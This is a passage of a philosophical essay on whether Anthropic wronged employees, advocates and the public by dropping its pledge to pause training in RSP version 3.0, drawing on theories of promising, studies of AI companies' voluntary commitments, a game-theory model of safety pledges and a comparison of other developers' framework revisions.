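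This solution is little help to a developer. A company can't guarantee that its models will be safe, but it can stop a training run. A developer might also offer excuses like the two that Brake rejects. Falling behind rivals is a loss to the promiser, like missing Venice. Anthropic also knew in 2023 that the pledge could hurt the company, since it described its requirements for more dangerous models as difficult constraints.

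Alida Liberman, in *For Better or for Worse*, replies that wedding vows are promises, but that people may break them for a wider range of reasons than Brake allows. An actor who has promised to bring home bread may break that promise to go to a once-in-a-lifetime audition, even though he has no moral duty to go. The more important the promise, the stronger the reason must be, and losing one's only chance of happiness is a strong enough reason to leave a marriage. Liberman also thinks that many solemn pledges apply only while a person holds a certain role. A politician's oath to uphold the constitution lapses when she leaves office, and a spouse's vow of fidelity lapses on divorce.

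If, on Liberman's account of roles, the pause bound Anthropic only while it built the most advanced models, the company could escape the pledge by no longer building them, but that is what the pledge required. Anthropic has stayed in the role and dropped the pledge, which is more like staying married and giving up fidelity. Liberman's broader point is more useful to the company, because it allows that a strong enough reason could justify breaking even a serious promise without the promisee's consent.

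### Breaking a promise without harming anyone

On this argument, Anthropic's duty survives even if nobody has lost anything, which many people find hard to believe. Murphy describes two farmers, Bert and Kurt, who agree on a Sunday that Kurt will help Bert on Monday and Bert will help Kurt on Tuesday. That evening Kurt learns that his nephew can help him instead, and he calls the deal off. Bert has had no chance to make other plans, so he is no worse off than he was that morning, and Kurt saves a day's work. Considering only the two of them, Murphy can't see why Kurt should still have to help.

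The dispute is over whether Bert was still entitled to Monday's help once Kurt changed his mind, so he can't settle it by answering that he has lost help he was entitled to. Someone who read the RSP, was pleased by it and did nothing differently is in Bert's position.

Shiffrin discusses a contrary case, adapted from one by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Harold gets a friend, Hedda, to promise not to tell his new colleagues about an embarrassing episode in his past. The promise makes no difference to what Harold does, and in Shiffrin's version he even expects her to gossip. Hedda still seems to have a duty to keep quiet.

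Faggion accepts that the promisee normally decides whether a promise still serves her, but holds that a promise doesn't bind when it has no point left. In another of Scanlon's examples, a mother promises her adult daughter a sewing machine that the daughter doesn't want and never will. The daughter can't reasonably call the machine a nuisance and still insist that her mother deliver it. This exception would not excuse Anthropic to most of its critics, since those who complain about losing the pause generally wanted it.

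Promises to the dead are perhaps the best evidence that a broken promise can wrong someone who loses nothing by it. Suppose a woman promises her dying brother that she will get his poems printed, and nobody else knows. After the funeral she throws the poems away because she needs the drawer. Her brother can't be disappointed, and he no longer has any plans she could disrupt. Most people would still say that she has wronged him, and that announcing at the graveside that she was withdrawing the promise would not have excused her.

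The case also suggests that a promise can still bind when nobody is left to release the promiser. But the brother could have released her while he was alive, so the case doesn't show that a promise can bind when nobody ever had that power. A pledge to the public may be a promise of this second kind.

Some philosophers would deny that the case is harmless. If people have interests that outlive them, the brother had an interest in his poems being read, and his sister has damaged it. Others would say that she showed bad character but wronged nobody. The first reply weakens the example as a defence of harmless wronging, but it doesn't help a developer much, because it broadens what counts as harm. If a man can be harmed by the loss of something he cared about, even though he will never know of it, so can an engineer who joined Anthropic, would have joined without the pledge, and cared a great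 deal whether the company would stop.

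## The view that the duty comes from reliance

On reliance theories, what a speaker owes depends on what other people did, or gave up, because they expected him to act as he said. This readily explains why an engineer who gave up a university post because of Anthropic's pause pledge seems to have a stronger complaint than someone who read the pledge, liked it and changed nothing. The difference is hard to explain if a promise simply lets the promisee decide whether it must be kept, since the two may both be promisees.

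### Expecting, hoping and relying

Suppose a concert hall announces that a late bus will run after Saturday's show. Tom believes the announcement, but he lives next door and doesn't need a bus. Mina hopes to take the bus but doubts it will come, so she brings her car. Joan leaves her car at home because she expects the bus. Tom expects the bus and Mina hopes for it, but only Joan relies on it, so only she has no way home if the hall cancels it.

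Joan relied on the announcement only if it affected what she did. If her car was at the garage all weekend, she would have come without it anyway. Similarly, an engineer who would have joined Anthropic for the salary and the colleagues did not rely on the pause pledge, however much she approved of it.

A person can rely on something without being sure of it. A researcher might have thought there was a 40 percent chance that Anthropic would stop when its policy required it to, and a 5 percent chance that any rival would. If she went to work at Anthropic because of that difference, she relied on the pledge, though she knowingly took a risk.

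Theories of promising differ over whether breaking a promise can wrong someone who did not rely on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Judith Jarvis Thomson treats a promise as an invitation to rely on it, that is, to plan around the promised act, and on views like hers breaking a promise wrongs the promisee only if she suffers some loss. On such a view, Tom would have no complaint about the bus. T. M. Scanlon's theory is less demanding, because he thinks it can be enough that the speaker deliberately gave someone an assurance she wanted.

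### When reliance creates a duty

People often rely on others without gaining a claim against them. A woman may get up each morning when she hears her neighbour's van start at seven. If he changes jobs and she oversleeps, he has not wronged her, because he never asked her to rely on the van.

In 1972 the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick proposed a principle under which a duty can arise without a promise: someone who has knowingly or intentionally induced another person to rely on him ought not to let her down. He treated promising as one way of inducing reliance, so his account did not need to assume that people have a special power to create duties by declaring them. Joseph Raz, who defended such a power, replied to him in the same symposium. The dispute affects what Anthropic has to answer for, because on Raz's view it matters whether the company undertook an obligation, while on MacCormick's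 it may be enough that the company got people to count on it.

Four conditions help determine how much a person's reliance should count. The first is whether the speaker invited it. Anthropic wanted rivals to copy its policy and officials to learn from it, so it invited both groups to take the pledge seriously. Employees also have a good case if recruiters used the pledge to attract them. A stock trader who bet on a competitor because he expected Anthropic to fall behind has a weak case.

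The speaker must also have known, or had good reason to believe, that people would rely on what he said, though he needn't know their names. For example, if a hall advertises a late bus, its managers know that some of the audience will come without cars.

On this view, the reliance must have been reasonable, given what the speaker said and what the listener could find out. It also matters how hard the decision is to undo. A customer who can switch suppliers in an afternoon has little to complain about if the company promptly tells him it has dropped the pledge. A researcher who gave up her post has a stronger complaint, because she cannot get it back once her department has filled it.

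### Scanlon's four principles

Scanlon gives the most detailed account of what a speaker owes people after raising their expectations. He thinks an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he uses this test to defend four principles about expectations, and only the last is specific to promises and similar assurances.

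| Principle | When it applies | How a speaker can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | He wants someone to act, and could get her to by falsely suggesting that he will do something in return | By not deceiving her |
| Due care | Others may lose heavily by relying on what he leads them to expect of him | By taking care not to create false expectations |
| Loss prevention | He has led someone, deliberately or carelessly, to expect something, and she will lose heavily if he doesn't do it | By a timely warning, by compensation or by doing it |
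| Fidelity | He has deliberately given someone an assurance she wanted, and both of them understand this | By doing it, unless she consents to his not doing it or he has a special justification |

The manipulation principle applies only if the speaker "has no intention" of doing his part (reproduced in full in Lee, *Scanlon's Principle M*). Anthropic would have violated the principle if its leaders had used the pledge to recruit people while never intending to pause. The public evidence doesn't support that serious accusation. Evan Hubinger, for one, saw a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause.

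A charge of carelessness is easier to make. Holden Karnofsky has conceded that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. If Anthropic let that impression spread when it had reason to know people were choosing jobs because of it, the company failed to take due care, even if everyone involved was sincere. Any such failure took place between 2023 and 2025, so publishing version 3.0 could not undo it.

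The loss-prevention and fidelity principles differ on whether a warning is enough. Suppose again that Ana has told Ben she will drive him to the airport on Friday. Under loss prevention, she can call on Wednesday, while he still has time to book a taxi, or call late and pay for the taxi, but under fidelity she still has to drive him. Pomona College's course notes on Scanlon, *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), explain that fidelity is the only one of the four principles that requires the speaker to do what the other person expects. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts*, Scanlon wrote that people can reasonably want a principle that "requires performance rather than compensation" and does not always accept a warning as adequate protection.

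Scanlon bases this stronger duty on what people want from an assurance. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, gives the example of a mother who makes her elder son promise to look after his brother while they travel abroad. She would like to stop worrying, but she mainly wants the younger boy to be safe. If the elder son phones on the third day to say he has stopped watching his brother, he has been honest, but she still doesn't have what she asked for. Many of Anthropic's critics are in her position. They wanted a dangerous training run to stop, and learning promptly that it may not stop is a poor substitute.

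The principle of fidelity would be harsh if it bound people by accident. Van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, imagines a man who tells his wife he is going to the hardware store, then realises he needs the auto parts shop. He is free to go there instead, because she wasn't seeking an assurance about where he would go and he wasn't trying to give her one. Thomsen notes that even a speaker who knows his listener wants an assurance can easily avoid the duty by saying he may change his mind.

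Anthropic's notice that its policy would evolve was much less plain than the statement Oliver Habryka has drafted. He thinks Anthropic's staff should have told people that the RSP was an internal document, published for transparency, and that it committed the company to nothing. Such a statement would have been easy to write, though it might have lost the company some recruits and goodwill. Those possible losses help explain why leaving it out could matter morally.

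### A researcher who took a job because of the pledge

Suppose a researcher resigned from a university in 2024 to design the tests that would trigger a pause at Anthropic. She would have stayed if the company had not pledged to pause, and her department has since hired someone else.

Anthropic announced the change before any pause had come due, but about two years too late for her. A warning prevents a loss only if it arrives while the listener can still protect herself, and she no longer could once she had resigned. The announcement helps her with later decisions, such as whether to turn down another university, but it doesn't give her back the old post. Under the loss-prevention principle, then, Anthropic could not meet its duty to her by publishing version 3.0. It would have to make up for her loss in some other way.

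Her loss is less obvious. If her salary doubled, she isn't poorer, but she may have given up a permanent job and the freedom to choose her own research, and she has put two years into tests that no longer do what she built them for. A fair account of her loss would also count what she gained, and some employees may have gained more than they lost.

Under the fidelity principle, the sum doesn't matter. If a recruiter knew she wanted assurance about the pause and gave it to get her to sign, Anthropic owes her the pause itself, unless she consents to the change or the company has a special justification. This is much harder to establish if she only read the policy online, because Scanlon's principle describes two parties who each know what the other wants and intends. Anthropic knew that readers in general wanted reassurance, but it knew nothing about her. A published pledge alone therefore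 fits the loss-prevention principle best, and a personal assurance can also fall under fidelity.

### An advocate who supported pledges instead of regulation

In 2023, people who worried about AI disagreed over what to ask governments for. Some, including Habryka, wanted legal limits on the computing power that companies could use for training. Others preferred to start with company commitments of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place". An advocate might have dropped a campaign for legal limits because he believed that the leading developers would stop on their own when their test results required it.

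The advocate's own loss is two or three years of campaigning, but if he was wrong to switch, most of the loss falls on the public, which might otherwise have had a law. If a father cancels the childminder because a neighbour has offered to watch his daughter, and the neighbour doesn't turn up, the father can complain on her behalf. The advocate has no comparable standing to complain on behalf of everyone a law would have protected. Nobody knows whether his campaign would have succeeded. Karnofsky says he has seen almost no political appetite for limiting training runs, while Habryka thinks there was more appetite for direct regulation than for conditional regulation.

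What the advocate was counting on also matters. Hubinger says he always presented responsible scaling policies as a route to regulation, and Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never one of the core goals. An advocate who supported the policies as a route to regulation relied on a political forecast, and Anthropic did not make that forecast false by rewriting its policy. METR's 2023 introduction to the idea, which a professional advocate should have read, suggested that companies include some flexibility in case less cautious rivals rushed ahead. But METR wanted any company that used this flexibility to state openly that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic changed the rule in advance and made no such admission, because it did not think its models had become that dangerous.

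A warning helps the advocate more than the researcher, because the advocate can resume his old campaign immediately, although he cannot recover a political opportunity that has passed.

### A sceptic who never believed the pledge

Someone who thought the pledge was empty from the start never expected the developer to keep it, so none of Scanlon's four principles gives her a claim. Scanlon accepts this even when an unreliable friend promises to repay a loan. Liberman thinks the friend still has to repay it, but Scanlon writes that the fidelity principle does not require him to.

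The loan makes this a confusing example, since borrowing money creates a debt whether or not the borrower promises anything. Southwood and Friedrich give a clearer one in *Promises beyond assurance*. A father promises to come to his daughter's soccer match. She would love him to come but doesn't believe he will, and she accepts the promise only because he insists. If he stays at home, most people would say he has let her down, even though he has done what she expected.

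If Scanlon is right about such cases, a company that breaks enough pledges will eventually owe nothing for breaking another, because nobody will believe its pledges. A defender of Scanlon could reply that an unreliable speaker can still act wrongly by trying to mislead people, even if he fails. That explains why he deserves criticism, but not why the daughter in particular has a complaint.

People who doubt a promise at first may also come to rely on it later. Passi (2023), in *Promising by Normative Assurance*, imagines an artist whose unreliable friend Abe promises to help install her work at an exhibition. She doubts him at first, but he turns up on time to every meeting over the following weeks, so she stops looking for paid help. As Passi reads Scanlon, the artist's expectation came too late to give Abe a duty of fidelity, since it was not a direct response to his promise. A person who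 distrusted the RSP in 2023 might similarly have come to trust it in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk was low enough without them. If she then joined the company partly because of that conduct, the loss-prevention principle would cover her even if the principle of fidelity did not.

Passi's own solution is that a promiser instead assures the promisee that he will wrong her if he breaks his promise. She can accept that assurance even if she doubts he will keep his word. This gives the daughter and the artist a complaint, but their actual reliance matters much less, and the theory comes close to the view that a promise gives the promisee a right.

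### Someone who has not heard

Suppose an engineer in Toronto read the RSP in 2024 and has not seen version 3.0. In June 2026, she turns down a job at a government institute to apply to Anthropic. She is still relying on the pause pledge, four months after the company publicly dropped it.

The loss-prevention principle requires reasonable steps, and what is reasonable depends on whom the company can reach. Anthropic can write to its employees, business partners and customers. It can't write to everyone who read the pledge online, and for those people the principle may require no more than a public announcement, which newspapers also reported. Once the engineer applies for a job, however, the company can reach her directly. If she tells a recruiter that she is applying because Anthropic would stop when its safeguards fell behind, the recruiter should correct her before she gives up anything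 else.

She also has some responsibility. Someone about to make a large sacrifice because of a two-year-old document should check whether it is still in force. Her excuse for not checking is weaker the longer ago the announcement was and the more she has at stake.

A public announcement therefore doesn't end everyone's reliance on the same day, because people who haven't heard it go on relying on the pledge. The researcher who resigned in 2024 has heard it, so she no longer expects a pause because of the old pledge, but she still lives with what she did when she expected one. Her complaint concerns past reliance, which no announcement can reverse. Someone who read version 3.0 and joined Anthropic the following week, trusting that it would pause anyway, relied on its leaders' character. He may have judged them correctly, but he can't base a complaint on a pledge he knew they had withdrawn.

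### Who relied, and how anyone could tell

These cases are invented, and the number of real people like them is disputed. When Karnofsky defended version 3.0 online, the commenter aysja replied that Anthropic had broken a meaningful promise that many people were relying on and using to make career decisions. Karnofsky responded by asking for specifics. He thought there was probably at least some truth in the claim, but he couldn't recall meeting such a case.

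Habryka's broader estimate is that about 60 percent of the talent and funding in AI safety moved into plans built on testing models and getting companies to commit to safeguards. Someone from METR replied that only two or three of its current employees had held full-time jobs in technical safety research before they joined. Even if Habryka's figure is right, it is weak evidence that people relied on Anthropic's pledge, because they had other reasons to test AI models. The results are useful to governments and the public whether or not any company pauses.

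Karnofsky's request is fair when someone wants Anthropic to make up for a personal loss. That person should be able to say what she gave up, when, and what she had read or heard by then. An email in which she turned down another offer and mentioned the pause would be strong evidence, unlike a recollection that she had always admired the company's caution. Few people keep such records, and current employees have reasons not to publish them, so the shortage of public examples doesn't show that there were few cases.

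The request for names is a weaker reply to the charge that Anthropic was careless. A company that hires many people who worry about AI risk, and publishes a pledge to stop if the risk gets too high, has good reason to think that some of them will take the pledge into account, even if it doesn't know which ones.

### Whether it was reasonable to rely

How AI companies have treated their other voluntary commitments can help us judge whether people should have trusted a safety pledge. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that leading companies made to the US government, most of them in 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and scored 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published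 by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

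A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, but the companies had mostly not promised to publish any, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Other scores may be too generous. For example, companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. The commitments were also vague and fairly easy to keep, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a company would halt a training run while its rivals carried on.

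These scores were not available in 2023, but they are some evidence that trusting AI companies in general would have been unwise, and that trusting Anthropic to do most of what it said was fairly sensible. The amendment procedure and the obvious losses from pausing were reasons for caution that people could see at the time, as was the wider exception for reckless competitors from October 2024. But people who heard from Anthropic's staff that the policy was binding had little reason to think they understood it better than the people who wrote it.

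A person also needed more evidence before taking a bigger risk in reliance on the pledge. A reader could reasonably expect Anthropic to work hard on its safeguards and announce any change openly. Giving up a permanent job in the belief that the company would certainly stop was a much bigger risk, and someone who did so without asking anyone at Anthropic was probably incautious. If she did ask, and an employee who helped write the policy told her it was firm, the company is badly placed to call her naive for believing the assurance.

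### Experiments on keeping one's word

Economists have studied whether people keep promises because they gave their word or because they don't want to disappoint anyone. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, Christoph Vanberg let pairs of participants exchange messages before they knew which of them would choose between two payouts. The chooser could take 14 and leave the other with nothing, or take 10 and give the other a five-in-six chance of getting 12. Many participants promised to choose the generous option.

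After the messages were sent, Vanberg gave about half the deciders a new partner and showed them the messages that partner had received from someone else. The recipients weren't told of the switch, so those who had received a promise expected the generous choice as much as before. Among deciders who had made a promise, about three-quarters chose generously when they kept their original partner, but only a little over half did when their new partner had received a promise from someone else. Since the recipients' expectations were similar in both groups, Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word.

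In 2017, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer ran an experiment that varied how much reason people had to expect that a promise to them would be kept. Chance could prevent a promiser from performing, and the promisee knew how likely that was. Promisers who turned out to be able to perform did so significantly more often when the promisee had had more reason to expect it. In 2019, Dorothee Mischkowski, Rebecca Stone and Stremitzer used written scenarios to test the motives of keeping a promise and meeting an expectation together. Each had its own effect, and people were especially reluctant to disappoint an expectation that a promise had created.

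These results make it hard to argue that people care only about others' expectations, or only about keeping their word, but they don't settle what anyone owes. Whether someone feels guilty about breaking a promise doesn't determine whether the promise binds them. Even if most people returned lost wallets because they feared getting caught, that fear wouldn't be the reason they ought to return them. The laboratory studies also involved individuals dealing with strangers over small sums, not companies with boards of directors that could announce two years later that a promise had been a mistake.

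### The circularity objection

The fidelity principle faces a problem of logic as well. It gives a promiser a duty because the promisee expects him to perform. But often the only reason she has to expect it is that he has a duty to. Kolodny and Wallace's *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003) presses this objection, which van Roojen sets out step by step. Applied to a man who promises to mow his neighbour's lawn, it runs as follows:

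1. For the neighbour to feel sure of the mowing because the fidelity principle requires it, the principle must already require it.
2. The principle requires it only if the man has led her to expect it.
3. He has led her to expect it only if she already feels sure that he will do it.
4. So she must first have become sure in some other way.

Scanlon replied that the process starts with a different wrong, that of trying to make someone believe one has a settled intention when one hasn't. If the neighbour thinks the man takes that wrong seriously, his words give her reason to believe he intends to mow, before any duty of fidelity exists. The reply is incomplete, because an honest man can intend something on Monday and change his mind by Wednesday. Anthropic may have done the same over a longer period.

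Van Roojen thinks that a small amount of initial confidence is enough. He and his partner once lost each other while driving two vehicles to Nebraska, before they had mobile phones. Each decided to call his parents' house, which made sense only if the other would call there too, and each could work out that the other would reason the same way. A promiser and promisee can reason similarly. His sincere statement that he will mow gives her a little reason to expect that he will. Her expectation makes the fidelity principle apply, which gives him more reason to mow and her more reason to expect it. Neither has to believe anything merely because it would be convenient. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, also defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity, but objects that his theory wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises at all.

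The objection is weaker in Anthropic's case than in the case of the lawn. In an example of Passi's, a man who wants to sell a horse can convince the buyer by explaining that he needs the money and has turned down five other offers. He doesn't have to say "I promise", so the buyer's expectation doesn't depend on a duty that doesn't yet exist. Anthropic gave its readers similar reasons. It described the tests, said it would arrange its finances so that it could afford to stop, and put a senior officer in charge of the policy. Someone who relied on those facts had grounds for expecting a pause apart from the word "commit".

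Other readers had little evidence beyond that word, so the circle is a problem in their case. Kolodny and Wallace answer that people can expect a promiser to perform because he benefits from an existing social practice of keeping promises and has a duty not to exploit it. Once the promisee has this first reason for confidence, Scanlon's principle can explain why the promiser owes performance to her in particular.

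## The view that the duty protects a shared practice of trust

Kolodny and Wallace's answer depends on the older conventionalist view that promising is a social practice, like money. Conventionalists think breaking a promise is wrong because it damages the practice or takes unfair advantage of the people who maintain it. If this view is right, a developer could do wrong by dropping a pledge even if nobody can name an employee who gave up another job because of it.

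### Hume and Rawls on promising

David Hume explained promising with a story about two farmers. One farmer's corn is ripe today, the other's will be ripe tomorrow, and neither can harvest his field alone. Whoever helps first has no assurance that the other will return the help, so without trust both lose their crops. Hume thought people invented promising to solve problems like this. Once a community treats certain words as binding, anyone who says them and doesn't follow through risks never being trusted again, which gives him a selfish reason to keep his word. People later come to feel that breaking a promise is also morally wrong, because they see how much everyone gains from the practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume contrasted promise-keeping with a father's care for his children, which comes naturally and needs no convention.

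In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls agreed that promises depend on rules, much as home runs depend on the rules of baseball. But rules don't create moral duties just by existing, since a criminal gang has rules too. Rawls thought a person must follow an institution's rules if the institution is just and she has voluntarily accepted its benefits. Someone who breaks a promise is therefore a free-rider, like a man who takes eggs from a roadside stall with an honesty box and doesn't pay. The farmer can leave eggs out only because most customers are honest. Rawls would object to such thefts even if they never closed the stall, which would be Hume's worry.

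### What Anthropic gained from its pledge

On Hume's account, dropping a safety pledge is a problem because people may stop believing pledges, and then no developer can use one to reassure anybody. The developer that dropped it should also expect to lose trust, and Anthropic has lost some. Mowshowitz no longer wants to hear its employees say they are "committed" to anything, and thinks they should now say "intending".

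On Rawls's account, it matters what Anthropic gained from the pledge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, accused its staff of using the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, expected that staff had dismissed some critics in this way. He also said the policy "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though a smaller one than talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. He disputed the charge about regulation, because he thought the pledge was supposed to make regulation more likely. Thomas had little reason to concede the first two points if they were false, so Anthropic very probably gained from the pledge, though nobody has measured how much.

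Thomas also said that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely open to staff from January 2025. Anthropic therefore continued to benefit from public belief in the pause for about a year while its employees discussed dropping it. The board approved the change only shortly before publication, but Anthropic could have told its readers earlier that the pledge was under review.

Rawls's account also gives Anthropic a defence, because a duty of fairness normally depends on other people doing their share. A commuter in a car pool may stop driving if nobody else ever takes a turn. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published on the day of the change, Holden Karnofsky pointed out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. That is a good answer to a complaint from a rival company, but a poor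 one to an employee who took a lower salary or a critic who stopped pressing the company, since both had done their share.

### Whom the free-rider wrongs

Scanlon objected that conventionalists pick out the wrong victims. If Anthropic's fault is free-riding on people who keep their promises, it has wronged a plumber who keeps hers and has never heard of AI safety. On this view, the engineer who got a founder's personal assurance has no stronger complaint than the plumber, which is hard to believe. Passi points out that if he promises to water his mother's flowers and doesn't, a bystander can disapprove, but only his mother can forgive him.

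Ronquist observes in a draft paper, *‘Trust me’*, that the promisee might not even be among the victims. Suppose a woman promises to have lunch with a friend who never keeps her promises. The friend contributes nothing to the practice, so on this view the woman would wrong millions of strangers, but not the friend, by staying home.

According to Ronquist, Liam Murphy accepts that a broken promise does not mainly wrong the promisee. Kolodny and Wallace avoid that conclusion by adding Scanlon's principle of fidelity, but Passi replies that this helps only promisees the principle covers. The daughter who never expected her father at the soccer match would still have no greater complaint than anyone else.

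Ronquist keeps the idea of free-riding but changes whose efforts the promise-breaker exploits. Even a person who gets nothing in return for a promise normally gains the promisee's trust. Her trust is useful to him and risky for her, so she contributes to the practice by giving it. If a woman promises to come to her best friend's birthday party, the friend believes her because of what she knows about the woman, whether or not strangers generally keep their promises. The woman has benefited only from her friend's trust, so if she doesn't come, she wrongs only her friend.

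Strangers know less about the promiser, and may trust a promise partly because most people are honest. Ronquist accepts that the promiser may then owe it to those honest people, as well as to the promisee, to keep the promise. But she suggests that their honesty may instead be like the roads that patients use to reach a hospital, which the health service needs but nobody counts as a contribution to it.

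If Ronquist is right, the plumber has no complaint, but the engineer does. So does someone who trusted Anthropic's pledge but did nothing differently because of it, though a strict reliance theory would deny this. Eliezer Yudkowsky never believed the pledge, so he gave the company no trust to exploit. The account is less convincing about promisers whom nobody trusts. Ronquist accepts that a promiser who gains neither trust nor anything else from a promise might break it without wronging the promisee, which seems too generous to the promiser. Anthropic can't use this exception, because it gained people's trust.

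### Accountability for a justified change

Ronquist doubts that promise-breakers can do much damage to promising in general, since people can stop trusting them. The practice of publishing safety pledges is much easier to damage. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found only twelve developers with published safety frameworks, so if a prominent one drops a central commitment, people may regard the rest differently.

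Protecting trust in pledges is one reason to hold Anthropic to account even if dropping the pause was the right choice. A pledge is useful only if people expect the developer to keep it when doing so becomes difficult, and they have more reason to expect this if breaking it brings a penalty. If critics waived the penalty whenever a developer had a good excuse, every developer would offer one, and outsiders would struggle to tell which excuses were true. For similar reasons, a library may fine a reader who returned a book late because her child was ill, even if the librarian thinks she was right to stay with the child.

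Mowshowitz and Oliver Habryka both take roughly this position. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should answer for making promises it was bound to break, and that a penalty would encourage developers to promise only what they can do. He says essentially nobody wants the company to make a senseless pause just because it once said it would. By his account, Karnofsky treats the angry reaction as a further reason to avoid hard commitments. Mowshowitz replies that the anger enforced those commitments. Karnofsky's approach also depends on people's reactions, because it relies on companies' fear of embarrassment, and missing a public goal is embarrassing only if people mind.

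The opposite worry is that critics will punish the most candid company. A reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety". If developers notice this, they may pledge nothing or loosen their pledges quietly. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw a related problem in its old policy, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold because doing so could trigger a pause.

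Weakening commitments without clearly saying so already seems to be common. Zhu compared successive versions of developers' frameworks and checked whether each company's account of a revision identified what had changed and in which direction. The companies failed to do this for 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 percent of those that strengthened one. The gap almost disappears if a vague mention counts as disclosure, and language models did much of the coding with no second human coder, so this is only modest evidence that companies are less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them.

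Anthropic was less candid in February 2026 than its admirers suggest. It explained at length why it was dropping its pledge to pause, but Zhu found that it did not mention 27 of the revision's 86 significant changes. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Critics can reduce the risk of punishing candour by treating hidden changes more harshly than announced ones, and by criticising companies that never pledge anything. This is difficult in practice because a company that announces a retreat gives critics the evidence, whereas finding a hidden one requires comparing two long documents.

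### A model of voluntary safety commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study what happens when developers can punish broken safety commitments. In its model, two developers race to finish a technology, and each either takes safety precautions throughout or skips them. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down. The developers share a small income in each round according to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that skipped precautions may lose everything in a disaster.

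In the main example, a careless developer moves one and a half times as fast as a careful one, and the race takes a careful developer about 100 rounds. If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, the model's formulas give these average payoffs per round:

| Developer's choice | Payoff if the rival is careful | Payoff if the rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| Careless | 76.2 | 38.5 |

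Each developer earns more by being careless, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both were careful. With these settings, individual and collective interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Below that range, the developers do best if both take the risk. Above it, careful behaviour spreads without any punishment.

Han and colleagues then let the developers agree beforehand to take precautions. The agreement holds only if both join. If one joins and then skips the precautions, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down, and a developer that punishes the other may lose some speed itself. A developer that openly declines to join can skip precautions without punishment. The model follows a population of 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

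Punishing all carelessness could suppress risk-taking even where the risk was low and both developers would have gained from it. Punishing only broken commitments avoided this and also reduced carelessness in much of the range where interests conflict. In the lower part of that range, the most successful players made the commitment, took precautions if their partner also made it, and raced if their partner refused. They also punished partners who broke it. But when punishment slowed the punisher as much as the player being punished, some players made the commitment and broke it anyway.

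Anthropic's 2023 pledge differed from this successful strategy because it applied whether or not rivals made the same commitment. Version 3.0 is somewhat closer, since Anthropic promises to match its rivals if they all have strong safeguards, but no rival has agreed to anything in return.

Han and colleagues' model leaves out the option Anthropic took, which was to announce its withdrawal before the commitment came due. The model counts anyone who joins and is then careless as a cheat. The results therefore support punishing secret breaches, but they can't show whether punishing an open renunciation does more good than harm.

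The model also includes only the developers' own gains and losses. In a disaster, the careless developer loses its winnings but the public is not harmed, so some of the risk-taking that the model treats as beneficial might be terrible for everyone else. A careful rival is not harmed either. By contrast, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms choosing how fast to develop AI, where a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

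Real developers also lack a reliable way to punish one another. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, found that AI companies revise their commitments unilaterally and that no forum requires them to justify their safety decisions. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation instead, but that may not slow a company down much. Thomas Hobbes thought that where nobody can enforce an agreement, whoever keeps his side first puts himself at his enemy's mercy. Anthropic argues similarly against pausing alone, though it fears for the public as well as for itself.

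### Whether other developers followed

Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic's change would make other companies less willing to bear costs for the sake of safety. Four other developers in Zhu's collection published revised frameworks between April and July 2026:

| Developer | Date in 2026 | Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Commitments strengthened | Commitments added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
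| Meta | April 7 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind | April 17 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI | June 30 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver, a South Korean internet company | July 7 | 11 | 4 | 9 |

These numbers don't show a general retreat, but a trivial change counts as much in them as an important one. Meta strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened, but it changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a particular test, replaced it with a general standard of acceptable risk, and published no account of its changes.

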